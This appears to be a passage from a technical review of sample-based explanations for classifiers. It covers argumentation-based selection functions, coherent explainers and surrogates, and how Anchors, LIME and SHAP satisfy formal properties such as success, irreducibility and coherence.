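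The other selection functions can drop every extension that explains a given instance. On the hiking sample, Card keeps only the largest extension, which contains the three reasons for not hiking. Everyone the classifier expects to hike therefore gets no explanation, and the existential rule does not change this because there is only one extension to accept arguments from.

| Selection function | Inference rule | Success | Coherence |
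|---|---|---|---|
| any of the seven | universal | no | yes |
| Max or Incl_i | existential | yes | no |
| Card, Card_i, Incl_c, Card_c or Mix | existential | no | no |

A "no" means the combination fails on at least one sample, and the two failures in the last row can come from different samples. Card with the existential rule is coherent on the hiking sample but not on the seven-instance one, where it explains everything. Amgoud and colleagues conclude that combinations that violate both properties are not reasonable, and include them only for completeness. A sample with no attacks has a single stable extension, and every combination returns all the minimal reasons.

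Among the coherent explainers, the paper recommends Mix for fields such as healthcare and banking, where individuals usually ask for explanations, because Mix prioritises the number of instances explained. It recommends Card_c for people who want to understand a classifier's overall behaviour, especially when there are many classes.

According to the paper, Card is less useful because the largest extension may consist mainly of arguments for one class. The paper gives E1 as an example and says all its arguments support class 0, but E1 contains arguments for all three classes. The problem does occur in the hiking sample.

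New data can also change Card's explanations a lot. Suppose we add an eighth person to the hiking sample, who has a vacation and a concert but no meeting or exhibition, and who the classifier predicts will hike. Amgoud uses this person to show that new data can refute {concert = 1, exhibition = 0} as a reason for not hiking. The four remaining arguments form four stable extensions of two arguments each. Card now keeps all four extensions, and no argument belongs to all of them. Under the universal rule, people 1, 3, 5 and 6 therefore lose all their explanations, including {vacation = 0} and {meeting = 1}, which the new person does not contradict.

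### The experiments

Amgoud and colleagues ran two experiments on five datasets: adult (census records), diabetes, lending, *Titanic* passengers, and criminal reoffending. They used shortened versions of the adult and reoffending datasets. Each sample contained a random share of the feature space.

The first experiment counted the reasons that do not clash with any others. These are the unattacked arguments, the only ones the cautious function accepts. The table gives their percentage for selected sample sizes.

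| Share of feature space sampled | Adult | Diabetes | Lending | *Titanic* | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 3.48 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 7.78 | 13.18 | 13.76 | 16.39 | 2.84 |
| 87.5% | 27.36 | 37.60 | 41.51 | 32.63 | 16.03 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The share of unattacked arguments rose steeply only when little of the feature space was missing. Real datasets usually cover a tiny fraction of their feature space, so the upper rows are the most realistic.

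The second experiment measured the percentage of instances that received at least one explanation from four coherent explainers, all of which use the universal rule.

| Selection function | Adult | Diabetes | Lending | *Titanic* | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max (the cautious function) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card_c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card | 40 | 60 | 48 | 43 | 48 |
| Card_i | 14 | 36 | 42 | 81 | 96 |

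The cautious function explained no instances on any dataset. Card explained 40% to 60% of instances, and Card_i explained 14% to 96%. The new functions recover many explanations that the cautious one discards, but on most of these datasets they still leave nearly half or more of the instances unexplained.

Card_c explained nothing because the datasets have only two classes. Any extension with at least one argument for each class covers both, so Card_c eliminates very few extensions, and the remaining ones have too little in common. This suggests that Mix, which the experiment did not include, would gain little over Card_i on these data, since it differs only in preferring extensions that cover more classes.

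Card_i explained about twice as many instances as Card on the *Titanic* and reoffending data, but only about a third as many on the adult data. Ties may account for some of the difference, as they do on the seven-instance sample, where Card_i explains two instances and Card explains five. This is a guess, because the paper does not report how many extensions each function kept.

The main text also does not give the sample sizes for the second experiment. The zeros for the cautious function imply that every argument was attacked, which happened only with small samples in the first experiment. The percentages could change considerably with larger samples.

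### What the percentages measure

Amgoud and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that correct explanations are very unlikely when the sample covers a small part of the feature space. But whether an argument is attacked does not establish whether it is true of the classifier.

The seven-instance sample shows how far apart the two quantities can be. None of its eight arguments is unattacked, so the experiment would have recorded 0%. Yet at least one of the eight must be true, whatever the classifier does outside the sample. The reasons of a2, a5 and a8 each match only one unsampled instance, (0,1,1,0). If the classifier puts it in class 0, a2 is true; if in class 1, a5 is true; and if in class 2, a8 is true.

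At most half of the arguments can be true. True arguments never attack each other, because sufficient reasons over the whole feature space never clash, so they all fit into one stable extension. The largest stable extensions here have four members. Some classifier that fits the sample makes all four arguments of E2 true, so this limit can be reached. The share of true arguments can thus be anything from 12.5% to 50%, although every argument is attacked.

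Even if every argument in E2 is true, each one has at least one false attacker. A sample that produces many false arguments can therefore disqualify the true ones too, so the percentages in the first table may greatly underestimate correctness. The size of the largest stable extension would have been a valid upper limit on the number of true arguments. Amgoud and colleagues could also have counted the true arguments directly by checking each argument against the whole feature space, which they had built for every dataset.

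The second experiment has a related problem, because an instance that counts as explained in the second table may have received a false explanation. The paper describes its coherent functions as guaranteeing correct explanations, but coherence guarantees only that all the explanations could be true together. Amgoud and colleagues were more precise in 2024, when they said the same functions satisfy coherence and irreducibility.

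The 2023 paper contains an example of this. It shows that a minimal sample-based reason can be wrong by supposing that the classifier assigns the unsampled instance (1,1,0,0) to class 1, which makes {f2 = 0, f3 = 0} false as a reason for class 0. Under the universal rule, Card, Incl_c, Card_c and Mix all return that reason as the only explanation for x3.

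## Explainers that give up short explanations

In 2024, Amgoud and colleagues introduced what they describe as the first sample-based explainers that explain every instance without a clash. These coherent explainers satisfy feasibility, success and coherence on every sample, so they have to give up irreducibility and return some longer explanations.

The extra length can be small. On the seven-instance sample of the previous section, the stable extension E2 explains every instance except x7 = (1,1,1,0), which belongs to class 2. Both minimal reasons for x7 clash with a reason in E2. The longer explanation {f0 = 1, f2 = 1, f3 = 0} does not, because it contradicts each of E2's reasons for other classes:

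- {f2 = 0, f3 = 0}, for class 0, on f2;
- {f2 = 1, f3 = 1}, for class 1, on f3;
- {f0 = 0, f2 = 1}, for class 1, on f0.

On the sample, f0 = 1 alone guarantees the class of x7. The other two literals only prevent clashes. If we add this three-literal explanation to E2, all seven instances have an explanation, and six of them keep a minimal one.

### Envelopes

The five explanations in this example form an envelope, which is a set of explanations that meets three conditions:

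- every member is a sample-based sufficient reason for some sampled instance;
- every sampled instance contains at least one member;
- members that explain different classes always contradict each other on some feature.

The exclusive-or sample has only two instances, x1 = (0,0) and x2 = (0,1), so we can list all its envelopes. The sample-based sufficient reasons for x1 are {f2 = 0} and x1 itself, and those for x2 are {f2 = 1} and x2 itself. Both reasons for x1 contain f2 = 0 and both reasons for x2 contain f2 = 1, so no reason for x1 clashes with a reason for x2. Any selection that includes at least one reason for each instance is therefore an envelope.

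| Envelope | Reasons for x1 | Reasons for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {f2 = 0} | {f2 = 1} |
| 2 | {f2 = 0} | x2 |
| 3 | {f2 = 0} | {f2 = 1}, x2 |
| 4 | x1 | {f2 = 1} |
| 5 | x1 | x2 |
| 6 | x1 | {f2 = 1}, x2 |
| 7 | {f2 = 0}, x1 | {f2 = 1} |
| 8 | {f2 = 0}, x1 | x2 |
| 9 | {f2 = 0}, x1 | {f2 = 1}, x2 |

The 2024 paper lists only envelopes 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, but the other four also meet its definition.

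Every sample has at least one envelope, the sample itself, because the complete descriptions of two different instances contradict each other. Adding any sample-based sufficient reason E to the sample also gives an envelope. If E did not contradict a sampled instance y of another class, y would contain E, since y has a value for every feature. But then y would be a counterexample to E, and E would not be a sample-based sufficient reason.

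Coherence therefore excludes only certain combinations of sample-based sufficient reasons, never a single reason on its own, even a false one. By the same argument, we can complete any clash-free set of reasons by explaining each remaining instance with its complete description.

### The characterisation theorem

Amgoud and colleagues prove that an explainer satisfies feasibility, success and coherence exactly when, for every sample, it draws all its explanations from a single envelope and gives each instance one or more of the envelope's members that the instance contains.

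Suppose first that an explainer satisfies the three axioms, and collect all the explanations it gives for a sample.

1. The three axioms imply validity, as we have seen, so every explanation in the collection is a sample-based sufficient reason.
2. By success and feasibility, every sampled instance contains at least one of them.
3. By coherence, explanations of different classes contradict each other.

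The collection is therefore an envelope.

An explainer that draws its explanations from an envelope in this way satisfies feasibility because it gives each instance only explanations that the instance contains, and success because it gives each instance at least one. It satisfies coherence because members of an envelope that explain different classes contradict each other.

The paper's definition is slightly too strict for this theorem because it requires the explainer to give each instance every member of the envelope that the instance contains. Explainer A, from the earlier comparison of two coherent explainers, satisfies all three axioms but does not meet this requirement. It gives {f1 = 0} for (0,0) and {f2 = 0} for (1,0), but does not return {f2 = 0} for (0,0), which also contains it. The theorem is correct if the explainer may choose among the members that an instance contains.

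The family also includes explainers that use the whole feature space, because true sufficient reasons never conflict. The three explainers below need only a sample of that space.

### The trivial explainer

The trivial explainer explains each instance by its complete description, so its envelope is the sample itself. It needs no computation, and its explanations are always true of the classifier. But it would explain a loan refusal by repeating the applicant's entire application, and Amgoud and colleagues call such an explanation "definitely not useful for users".

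Even this explainer works only for some kinds of data. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* proves that every instance has a sufficient reason exactly when no instance is part of another with a different label. Texts, like the molecules mentioned earlier, may not meet this condition. If a classifier labels "great" as positive and "not great" as negative, no part of "great" guarantees a positive label, because every part of it also appears in "not great".

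Success, feasibility and coherence then conflict even for an explainer with full access to the classifier. Any explanation of "great" also applies to "not great", where it conflicts with any explanation of "not great" itself. The paper examines ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and texts, and nine of them contain at least one such pair.

### The irrefutable explainer

The irrefutable explainer takes all the sample-based sufficient reasons for the sampled instances, whatever their length. It keeps those that do not clash with any other, then returns the remaining reasons that each instance contains.

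The cautious function of 2021 does the same but uses only minimal reasons, so it can leave instances unexplained. The irrefutable explainer can always return an explanation, because a complete instance never conflicts with a valid reason for another class.

The difference shows in the hiking sample, where the cautious function explains nobody. To avoid every clash, an explanation for not hiking must contradict both {vacation = 1} and {meeting = 0}, and an explanation for hiking must contradict {vacation = 0}, {meeting = 1} and {concert = 1, exhibition = 0}. The table lists the irrefutable explanations from which no literal can be dropped.

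| Person | Hikes? | Irrefutable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 6 | no | {vacation = 0, meeting = 1} |
| 2 | yes | {vacation = 1, meeting = 0, concert = 0} |
| 4 | yes | {vacation = 1, meeting = 0, concert = 0}; {vacation = 1, meeting = 0, exhibition = 1} |
| 7 | yes | {vacation = 1, meeting = 0, exhibition = 1} |

All these explanations are true of the classifier, because the sample contains every instance that matches them. For the same reason, they give no information about anyone outside the sample, such as a person with neither a vacation nor a meeting.

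An explanation is called irrefutable if no other sample-based reason conflicts with it, so an irrefutable explanation can still be false. On the exclusive-or sample, {f2 = 0} is irrefutable because it conflicts with no reason for x2, but a single query at (1,0) refutes it.

The explainer can also withdraw an explanation that new data do not contradict. Amgoud and colleagues give an example with (0,0) in class 0 and (1,0) in class 1, where {f1 = 0} is an irrefutable explanation of (0,0). If we add (1,1) in class 1, {f2 = 1} becomes a reason for class 1 and conflicts with {f1 = 0} at the unsampled instance (0,1). The explainer then drops {f1 = 0}, although (1,1) does not match it.

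### Testing for clashes in polynomial time

A sample can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so comparing an explanation E with each of them could take too long. Amgoud and colleagues show that one comparison per sampled instance of another class is enough. For each such instance y, the test has two steps:

1. Remove from y every literal that contradicts E. What remains is the largest part of y that is consistent with E.
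2. Check whether this part is a sample-based sufficient reason for the class of y.

If it is a sufficient reason, it clashes with E, so E is not irrefutable. If it is not, some sampled instance of another class matches it. That instance also matches every smaller part of y that is consistent with E, so none of those parts is a sufficient reason either.

With m instances and n features, there are at most m of these checks, and each takes O(mn) time. The whole test therefore takes O(m²n) time, although the paper states the looser bound O(m²n²). One can shorten an explanation by starting from the complete instance and trying to delete each literal in turn, as in the deletion algorithm. This requires n tests and O(m²n²) time in total.

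That is m times the bound for finding a minimal sample-based reason. For ten thousand instances and thirty features, it is 90 billion steps rather than 9 million.

### The surrogate explainer

A surrogate is a second classifier that stands in for the one we want to explain. The surrogate explainer uses a surrogate that agrees with the original classifier on every sampled instance, then returns the surrogate's sufficient reasons over the whole feature space.

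These explanations are coherent because a single classifier's sufficient reasons never clash. Coherence requires using the same surrogate for the whole sample, since sufficient reasons from two surrogates could clash.

Amgoud and colleagues suggest a decision tree, which classifies an instance by testing one feature after another until it reaches a leaf labelled with a class. A tree can always fit the sample perfectly, since one can keep splitting the sample until each leaf contains instances of only one class. With two-valued features, standard algorithms take O(mn²) time to build the tree, because each instance passes at most n tests and the algorithm considers up to n features for each test.

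One tree that fits the seven-instance sample has five leaves:

- f2 = 0 and f3 = 0: class 0;
- f2 = 0 and f3 = 1: class 2;
- f2 = 1 and f3 = 1: class 1;
- f2 = 1, f3 = 0 and f0 = 0: class 1;
- f2 = 1, f3 = 0 and f0 = 1: class 2.

The tests on the path to a leaf are always a sufficient reason for the tree's decision, but some may be unnecessary. The instance x1 = (0,0,1,0) reaches the fourth leaf. We can drop f3 = 0 from its explanation, because {f0 = 0, f2 = 1} already contradicts the tests for every leaf of class 0 or 2. Checking an explanation against all the leaves takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

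The next table compares the irrefutable explanations of the seven instances with those from the tree. It again leaves out explanations that could be shortened. The trivial explainer would use all four literals for every instance.

| Instance | Class | Irrefutable | From the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = (0,0,1,0) | 1 | {f0 = 0, f1 = 0, f2 = 1} | {f0 = 0, f2 = 1} |
| x2 = (0,0,1,1) | 1 | {f0 = 0, f1 = 0, f2 = 1}; {f0 = 0, f2 = 1, f3 = 1} | {f0 = 0, f2 = 1}; {f2 = 1, f3 = 1} |
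| x3 = (0,1,0,0) | 0 | the whole instance | {f2 = 0, f3 = 0} |
| x4 = (0,1,0,1) | 2 | {f1 = 1, f2 = 0, f3 = 1} | {f2 = 0, f3 = 1} |
| x5 = (0,1,1,1) | 1 | {f0 = 0, f2 = 1, f3 = 1} | {f0 = 0, f2 = 1}; {f2 = 1, f3 = 1} |
| x6 = (1,1,0,1) | 2 | {f1 = 1, f2 = 0, f3 = 1} | {f2 = 0, f3 = 1} |
| x7 = (1,1,1,0) | 2 | the whole instance | {f0 = 1, f2 = 1, f3 = 0} |

The tree's explanations are shorter, but they depend on the choice of tree. Another tree, which tests f0 first and puts every instance with f0 = 1 in class 2, fits the sample just as well. It explains x7 by {f0 = 1} alone, but its explanation of x3 has three literals. The two trees disagree on four of the nine unsampled instances, and the sample gives no reason to prefer either.

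### Antelopes and crows

Amgoud and colleagues compare the two methods on the zoo dataset, which describes 101 animals by 16 features and divides them into seven classes. They assume the classifier labels every animal correctly.

The minimal reasons {milk = 1} for the antelope and {feathers = 1} for the crow clash. The irrefutable explanation reported for classifying the antelope as a mammal avoids every such clash, but it has 14 literals. Eight describe properties the antelope has: it gives milk, breathes, counts as cat-sized, and has hair, teeth, a backbone, a tail and four legs. The other six describe properties it lacks: it has no feathers, lays no eggs, does not fly or live in water, and is neither venomous nor a predator.

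Dropping any literal would cause a clash. For example, feathers = 0 is necessary because it is the only literal that contradicts {feathers = 1}, a sample-based reason for "bird". Because many of the animals are not mammals, there are many such reasons to contradict.

Amgoud and colleagues built the surrogate with ID3, a standard algorithm for building decision trees. The tree tests milk first because milk separates all the mammals in the dataset from the other animals. The tree's only minimal explanation of the antelope is {milk = 1}, and its explanation of the crow is {milk = 0, feathers = 1}.

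The surrogate removes the clash by adding milk = 0 to the crow's explanation, which in effect assumes that an animal with feathers and milk is a mammal. A tree that tested feathers first could fit the data equally well. It would explain the crow by {feathers = 1} and add feathers = 0 to the antelope's explanation. ID3's rule for selecting features determined which tree was built, and the original classifier may classify an animal with feathers and milk as a mammal or a bird.

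### Every envelope belongs to a surrogate

Every coherent explainer chooses its explanations from the sufficient reasons of some surrogate. For every envelope, some classifier that fits the sample makes all the explanations in it true, as we saw when discussing false but coherent explanations. Conversely, sufficient reasons of any classifier that fits the sample form an envelope if they cover every sampled instance.

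Amgoud and colleagues note that we can write this classifier as a decision list, a series of rules of the form "if an instance matches E, assign class c". The order of the rules does not matter because rules for different classes never apply to the same instance. They say the list needs at most one rule per sampled instance. But an envelope may contain several explanations of the same instance, and the construction in the proof uses all of them.

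For the seven-instance sample, the envelope built from E2 at the start of this section gives five rules, which together classify all sixteen possible instances exactly as the five-leaf tree does. So when we extended E2 to cover x7, we implicitly chose a surrogate.

Envelopes can vary widely in how much they assume about the classifier. Nine instances are missing from the sample, and each could belong to any of three classes, so 3⁹ = 19,683 classifiers fit the data. Only one of these classifiers makes all the tree's explanations true. The trivial and irrefutable explanations are true of all 19,683, because on this sample they match only sampled instances. All three sets of explanations are still coherent.

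### True explanations that get lost

Any coherent explainer that works from a sample may fail to return some of the classifier's true sufficient reasons. Amgoud and colleagues call the requirement to return all of them "fidelity", which is the same condition as their strong completeness axiom.

The irrefutable explainer violates fidelity because it can discard a true reason that conflicts with a false one. Suppose the classifier assigns class 1 only to (0,1), and the sample contains every instance except (1,1). Then {f1 = 1} is a true sufficient reason for putting (1,0) in class 0. But {f2 = 1} is a sample-based reason for class 1, and both reasons apply to (1,1). The explainer discards both, although only {f2 = 1} is false at (1,1). It still returns {f2 = 0} for (1,0), which is also a true sufficient reason.

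A surrogate can miss a true reason and return a false one. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), fit a decision tree to seven of the sixteen instances of a classifier with four binary features. The tree tests only the first feature, so its explanation for the class of (1,1,1,1) is {x1 = 1}. This explanation is false for the classifier, which assigns a different class to three of the eight instances with x1 = 1.

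The sample also supports {x2 = 1, x4 = 1}, which is true over the whole feature space. The tree excludes this reason because it assigns every instance with x1 = 0 to the other class. An explainer that returned all the minimal sample-based reasons would include both the true explanation and the false one without distinguishing them.

No coherent explainer that has access only to the classes of the sampled instances can satisfy fidelity. Every sample-based sufficient reason is true of at least one classifier that fits the sample, so the explainer would have to return every sample-based reason to guarantee that it returns all the true ones. On many samples, some of these reasons conflict.

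The problem disappears when the sample is the whole feature space, because all the sample-based reasons are then true. Amgoud and colleagues point out that the irrefutable explainer returns exactly the true sufficient reasons in this case. A surrogate that agrees with the classifier on the whole space returns them too, because it is the same function, although Amgoud and colleagues present the result as an advantage over surrogates.

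### Work since 2024

The coherent explainers appear to have had no direct follow-up in 2025 or 2026. Research on sample-based explanations has continued, but it has focused mainly on computing minimal reasons faster and finding new uses for them.

Marques-Silva and colleagues reduce the time for finding one minimal sample-based reason from O(mn²) to O(mn). For each sampled instance of another class, their algorithm counts how many literals of the current explanation contradict that instance. Deleting a literal lowers some of the counts. If any count reaches zero, that instance matches the explanation, so the algorithm restores the literal. The algorithm is faster because it updates the counts instead of checking the whole sample again after each deletion.

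They tested their methods on 30 datasets, the largest with over a million rows. Finding one minimal reason took at most 71.3 seconds, not counting a preparatory step that took almost nine hours in the slowest case. They cite the 2024 paper but do not address coherence.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) uses sample-based reasons to estimate a version of SHAP scores, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The estimate requires testing very many feature sets for sufficiency, so each test must be fast. The paper notes that the results are rigorous only with respect to the sample. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also defines explanations of black-box models relative to a sample.

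The 2024 paper proposed an axiomatic study of contrastive explanations from samples, which describe what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. The 2026 study of counterfactuals by Amgoud and Cooper covers similar explanations but defines them over the whole feature space. Requiring success again rules out combinations of other axioms, because success belongs to all seven of the incompatible sets of axioms they identify.

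Amgoud and colleagues also leave open how to design a coherent explainer that runs in polynomial time and recovers as many true reasons as possible. They suggest using constraints on the features to resolve some of the clashes. In the zoo example, a constraint that no animal has both feathers and milk would let an explainer keep both {milk = 1} and {feathers = 1}.

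## Which common explainers satisfy the properties

Amgoud and colleagues designed the explainers in the last two sections to satisfy particular axioms. The designers of the best-known explainers, Anchors, LIME and SHAP, had other aims, so we have to work out which axioms their tools satisfy. LIME and SHAP return numerical scores, so for them the answer also depends on how we turn the scores into sets of literals.

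### Formal explainers

A formal explainer has a complete description of the classifier and returns reasons that hold over the whole feature space. It satisfies success and coherence, and also irreducibility if it removes unnecessary literals.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, built such an explainer for boosted trees, a widely used model that adds up the scores of many small decision trees. Their tool, XPlainer, translates the model into logical constraints. Each binary feature becomes a yes-or-no variable, each tree contributes a number that depends on those variables, and the class with the highest total wins. XPlainer then runs the deletion algorithm with a solver in place of a sample. Before XPlainer drops a literal, the solver searches the whole feature space for an instance that contains the remaining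 literals but has a different class. If none exists, XPlainer drops the literal.

One example uses the zoo dataset and a very simple model with one tree per class and one test per tree. The model classifies the pit viper as a reptile, and XPlainer returns six literals: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model classifies every instance with these six values as a reptile, whatever its other features.

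The algorithm calls the solver n times for n features, and a single call can take exponential time in the worst case. XPlainer's run times were still generally comparable to those of LIME and Anchors on the five datasets that Ignatiev and colleagues used in 2019.

Constraints on the features can make explanations even harder to compute. In the example classifier that returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, "pregnant" is a redundant reason because "woman" covers every pregnant person and more. Cooper and Amgoud define explainers that discard such reasons. Even testing whether a sufficient reason survives this selection is Π₂ᴾ-complete, and researchers believe this class is harder than co-NP. However, one of these explainers satisfies all seven properties they consider, including success, irreducibility and coherence. Its sample-based version runs in polynomial time but does not satisfy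 coherence.

As of 2025, scalability and the length of explanations were still the most significant drawbacks of formal methods, according to Marques-Silva and colleagues. These methods also need a logical description of the model. Such a description is hard to write for some types of model, such as kernel-based support vector machines, and may reveal details that the owner wants to keep secret. How well the methods scale depends as much on the type of model as on its size, so there is no fixed limit on the number of features. Amgoud and Cooper noted in 2026 that some explanation problems can be solved in polynomial time for decision trees and for monotonic functions, whose output never falls when an input rises.

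Some rule-based models can be explained without a solver. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, study models made of unordered rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". If the rules are coherent, meaning that no two rules for different classes can apply to the same instance, then any rule that applies to an instance is a sufficient reason for its class, and a person can read the explanation off the model. Decision trees always have this property, because each instance follows only one path, although a path may contain unnecessary conditions. Siala and colleagues found that well-known tools for learning rules often produce overlapping rules, redundant conditions or both.

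### What the 2025 method achieves from a sample

The fast algorithm of Marques-Silva and colleagues returns minimal sample-based reasons, so it satisfies success, irreducibility and validity on the sample. By the impossibility theorem, it cannot also be coherent. Its main theoretical contribution is a link between these reasons and contrastive explanations, which name features one could change to get a different class.

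In their example, the instance to be explained is (1,1,1,1), of class 1, and the sample contains four instances of class 0. We list the features on which each of the four differs from it:

| Sampled instance of class 0 | Features that differ |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
| (0,0,1,0) | x1, x2, x4 |
| (0,0,1,1) | x1, x2 |
| (0,1,1,0) | x1, x4 |

Each list is a contrastive explanation, because giving those features their sampled values changes the class. The minimal lists are {x1, x2} and {x1, x4}. A reason for class 1 is valid on the sample if it fixes at least one feature from every list, because it then contradicts every sampled instance of class 0. The minimal reasons that do this are {x1 = 1}, the false reason from the previous section's example, and {x2 = 1, x4 = 1}, the true one.

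New data cannot refute a sample-based contrastive explanation, because a sampled instance already proves that each listed change works, though a smaller change may turn out to be enough. When Marques-Silva and colleagues add the other nine instances of the feature space, the contrastive explanation {x1, x2} shrinks to {x2}, while the reason {x1 = 1} is no longer sufficient and has to grow to {x1 = 1, x2 = 1}. They call sample-based contrastive explanations "pessimistic" and sample-based reasons "optimistic".

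The experiments covered ten random instances from each of 30 datasets, which had between 10 and 250 features. Once the minimal contrastive explanations were available, listing up to 10,000 reasons, shortest first, took at most 139.2 seconds. Finding a shortest reason took at most 66.8 seconds, although the problem is NP-hard. Listing all the reasons would often be infeasible. For example, if the minimal contrastive explanations are n/2 separate pairs of features, there are 2^(n/2) minimal reasons, because each reason can include either feature from each pair. Finding a single reason doesn't require the preparatory step that took almost nine hours on one dataset, since the algorithm also works from the unreduced lists, which take only O(mn) time to compute.

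The experiments explain the labels recorded in the datasets and involve no trained model. Success is guaranteed only for labels that come from a classifier, because a classifier always gives the same instance the same class. If two records in a dataset agree on every feature but have different labels, even the complete record is not a valid reason for its label.

### Anchors

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published Anchors in 2018, two years after LIME. An anchor for an instance x is a rule made of literals of x, and the tool judges each rule by its precision and coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, defines precision with a distribution D of instances that one can sample:

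- precision of E = Pr(κ(z) = κ(x) | E ⊆ z), with z drawn from D;
- coverage of E = Pr(E ⊆ z), with z drawn from D.

Precision is what Dasgupta and colleagues call sufficiency, with D as the distribution. The method in the 2016 paper searched for the shortest rule with high precision. The later version, as *MAnchors* (2025) formulates it, searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ (0.95 by default) with probability at least 1 − δ.

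The search builds a rule from nothing:

1. It starts with the empty rule and forms candidates by adding one literal of x at a time.
2. For each candidate, it samples instances that match the rule, queries the classifier on them, and estimates the precision. It draws more samples where the ranking of the candidates is still uncertain.
3. It keeps the few most precise candidates and extends each by another literal.
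4. Once some rules reach the threshold with the required confidence, it returns the one with the largest coverage.

The complete instance has a precision of 1, so at least one rule always reaches the threshold, and a search that can continue to the complete instance satisfies success. Feasibility holds because the rule contains only literals of x. Non-triviality can fail. For example, if a model refuses 97% of the applications in D, the empty rule has a precision of 0.97 as an explanation for a refusal, and no other rule has greater coverage.

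Anchors violates validity because it tolerates exceptions. Since success, feasibility and coherence together imply validity, it cannot be coherent either.

For an example at the default threshold, suppose a college considers six yes-or-no features: whether an applicant passed the entrance exam and whether they have each of five other qualifications. It admits applicants who passed the exam and have at least one of the five. Suppose also that D gives all 64 instances the same probability and that Anchors computes every precision exactly, without sampling error.

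The classifier admits 31 of the 32 instances that match the rule {exam = 1}, so the rule's precision is about 0.97. No other rule for an admitted applicant has as much coverage and reaches the threshold, so Anchors explains every admission by {exam = 1}. The one rejected applicant among the 32 passed the exam but has none of the five qualifications. The rule with the largest coverage that explains her rejection is the absence of all five, with a precision of 1. She matches both rules, which support opposite decisions.

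A high threshold does limit how often such conflicts arise. Let A and B be rules for different classes, both with a precision of at least τ under the same distribution. Every instance that matches both is an exception to at least one of them. The exceptions to A have a probability of at most (1 − τ)Pr(A), and similarly for B. Therefore:

Pr(A and B both apply) ≤ (1 − τ)(Pr(A) + Pr(B)).

In the admission example, the bound is about 0.027 and the true probability is 1/64, about 0.016. A bound above zero cannot guarantee coherence. Even with τ = 1, two rules may clash at instances that D never produces, as sample-based reasons do. The bound also fails if Anchors uses a different distribution for each instance it explains, which the definition in *Nothing Else Matters* allows.

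An exact search over a distribution that gives every instance some probability would satisfy irreducibility. If a valid rule contained an unnecessary literal, dropping it would leave the precision at 1 and increase the coverage, so the search would have ranked the shorter rule higher. The actual search does not guarantee irreducibility, because it considers only some candidates and estimates their precision.

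### The 2022 abstraction of Anchors and LIME

*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* groups Anchors and LIME in one family because both generate explanations from a dataset. The paper assumes a function that selects a "fragment" of the feature space, and this fragment must contain at least one instance of each class. The abstract explainer takes a class and returns every minimal set of literals that matches some instance in the fragment but none of another class. A set is minimal if removing any literal would make it match an instance of another class in the fragment.

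The paper proves that this explainer satisfies success, non-triviality, feasibility and irreducibility. It violates coherence and representativity, although every instance in the fragment matches a reason for its class. The explainer does satisfy coherence when the fragment is the whole feature space.

The abstraction leaves out much of how Anchors and LIME work. Both tools explain single instances rather than whole classes, and both can draw a new sample around each instance instead of using the same fragment for every class. Anchors also allows some exceptions within the fragment, which the abstract explainer does not. The theorem therefore does not by itself prove that Anchors is incoherent, though the admission example does. The gap is larger for LIME, which returns weights rather than the sets of literals that the abstract explainer returns.

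### LIME and SHAP

LIME approximates a classifier near one instance with a linear model. According to *MaNtLE* (2023), it samples perturbed versions of the instance, typically 5,000 for tabular data, queries the classifier on them, and fits the linear model to the outputs. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, scores features using Shapley values from game theory. When the features of an instance are revealed one at a time, each may change the expected output. A feature's score is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

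Coherence applies to scores only after we choose how to convert them into literals. Two natural choices are to keep every literal whose score favours the predicted class, or to keep only the literal with the highest score. We can compare them on a classifier that returns 1 only when f1 = f2 = 1, with unrevealed features equally likely to be 0 or 1. The scores below measure support for the predicted class, and ties go to f1.

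| Instance | Class | Score of f1 | Score of f2 | All favourable literals | Highest-scoring literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} | {f1 = 0} |
| (0,1) | 0 | 3/8 | −1/8 | {f1 = 0} | {f1 = 0} |
| (1,0) | 0 | −1/8 | 3/8 | {f2 = 0} | {f2 = 0} |
| (1,1) | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | {f1 = 1, f2 = 1} | {f1 = 1} |

For (1,1), the probability of class 1 is 1/4 before any feature is known. Revealing the first feature raises it to 1/2, and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each feature comes first in one order and second in the other, so its score is the average of the two increases, 1/4 and 1/2, which is 3/8.

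Whether the scores give coherent explanations depends on how they are converted into sets of literals. Keeping all the favourable literals gives sufficient reasons for every instance, so these explanations are coherent. Keeping only the highest-scoring literal gives {f1 = 1} for class 1 and {f2 = 0} for class 0, which are incoherent because the instance (1,0) satisfies both.

Keeping all the favourable literals does not always work either. One counterexample is a classifier on four binary features that returns 1 when all four equal 1, or when f1 = 0 and the other three are not all 1. For the instance (1,1,1,1), revealing f1 = 1 early makes class 1 less likely, because the features still unknown are unlikely to all be 1. Revealing it last makes class 1 certain. The probability of class 1 changes by −3/8, −1/4, 0 or 1/2 when f1 is revealed first, second, third or last. The score of f1 is the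 average of these changes, −1/32, and each of the other features scores 17/96. The conversion therefore drops f1 and returns {f2 = 1, f3 = 1, f4 = 1} for class 1.

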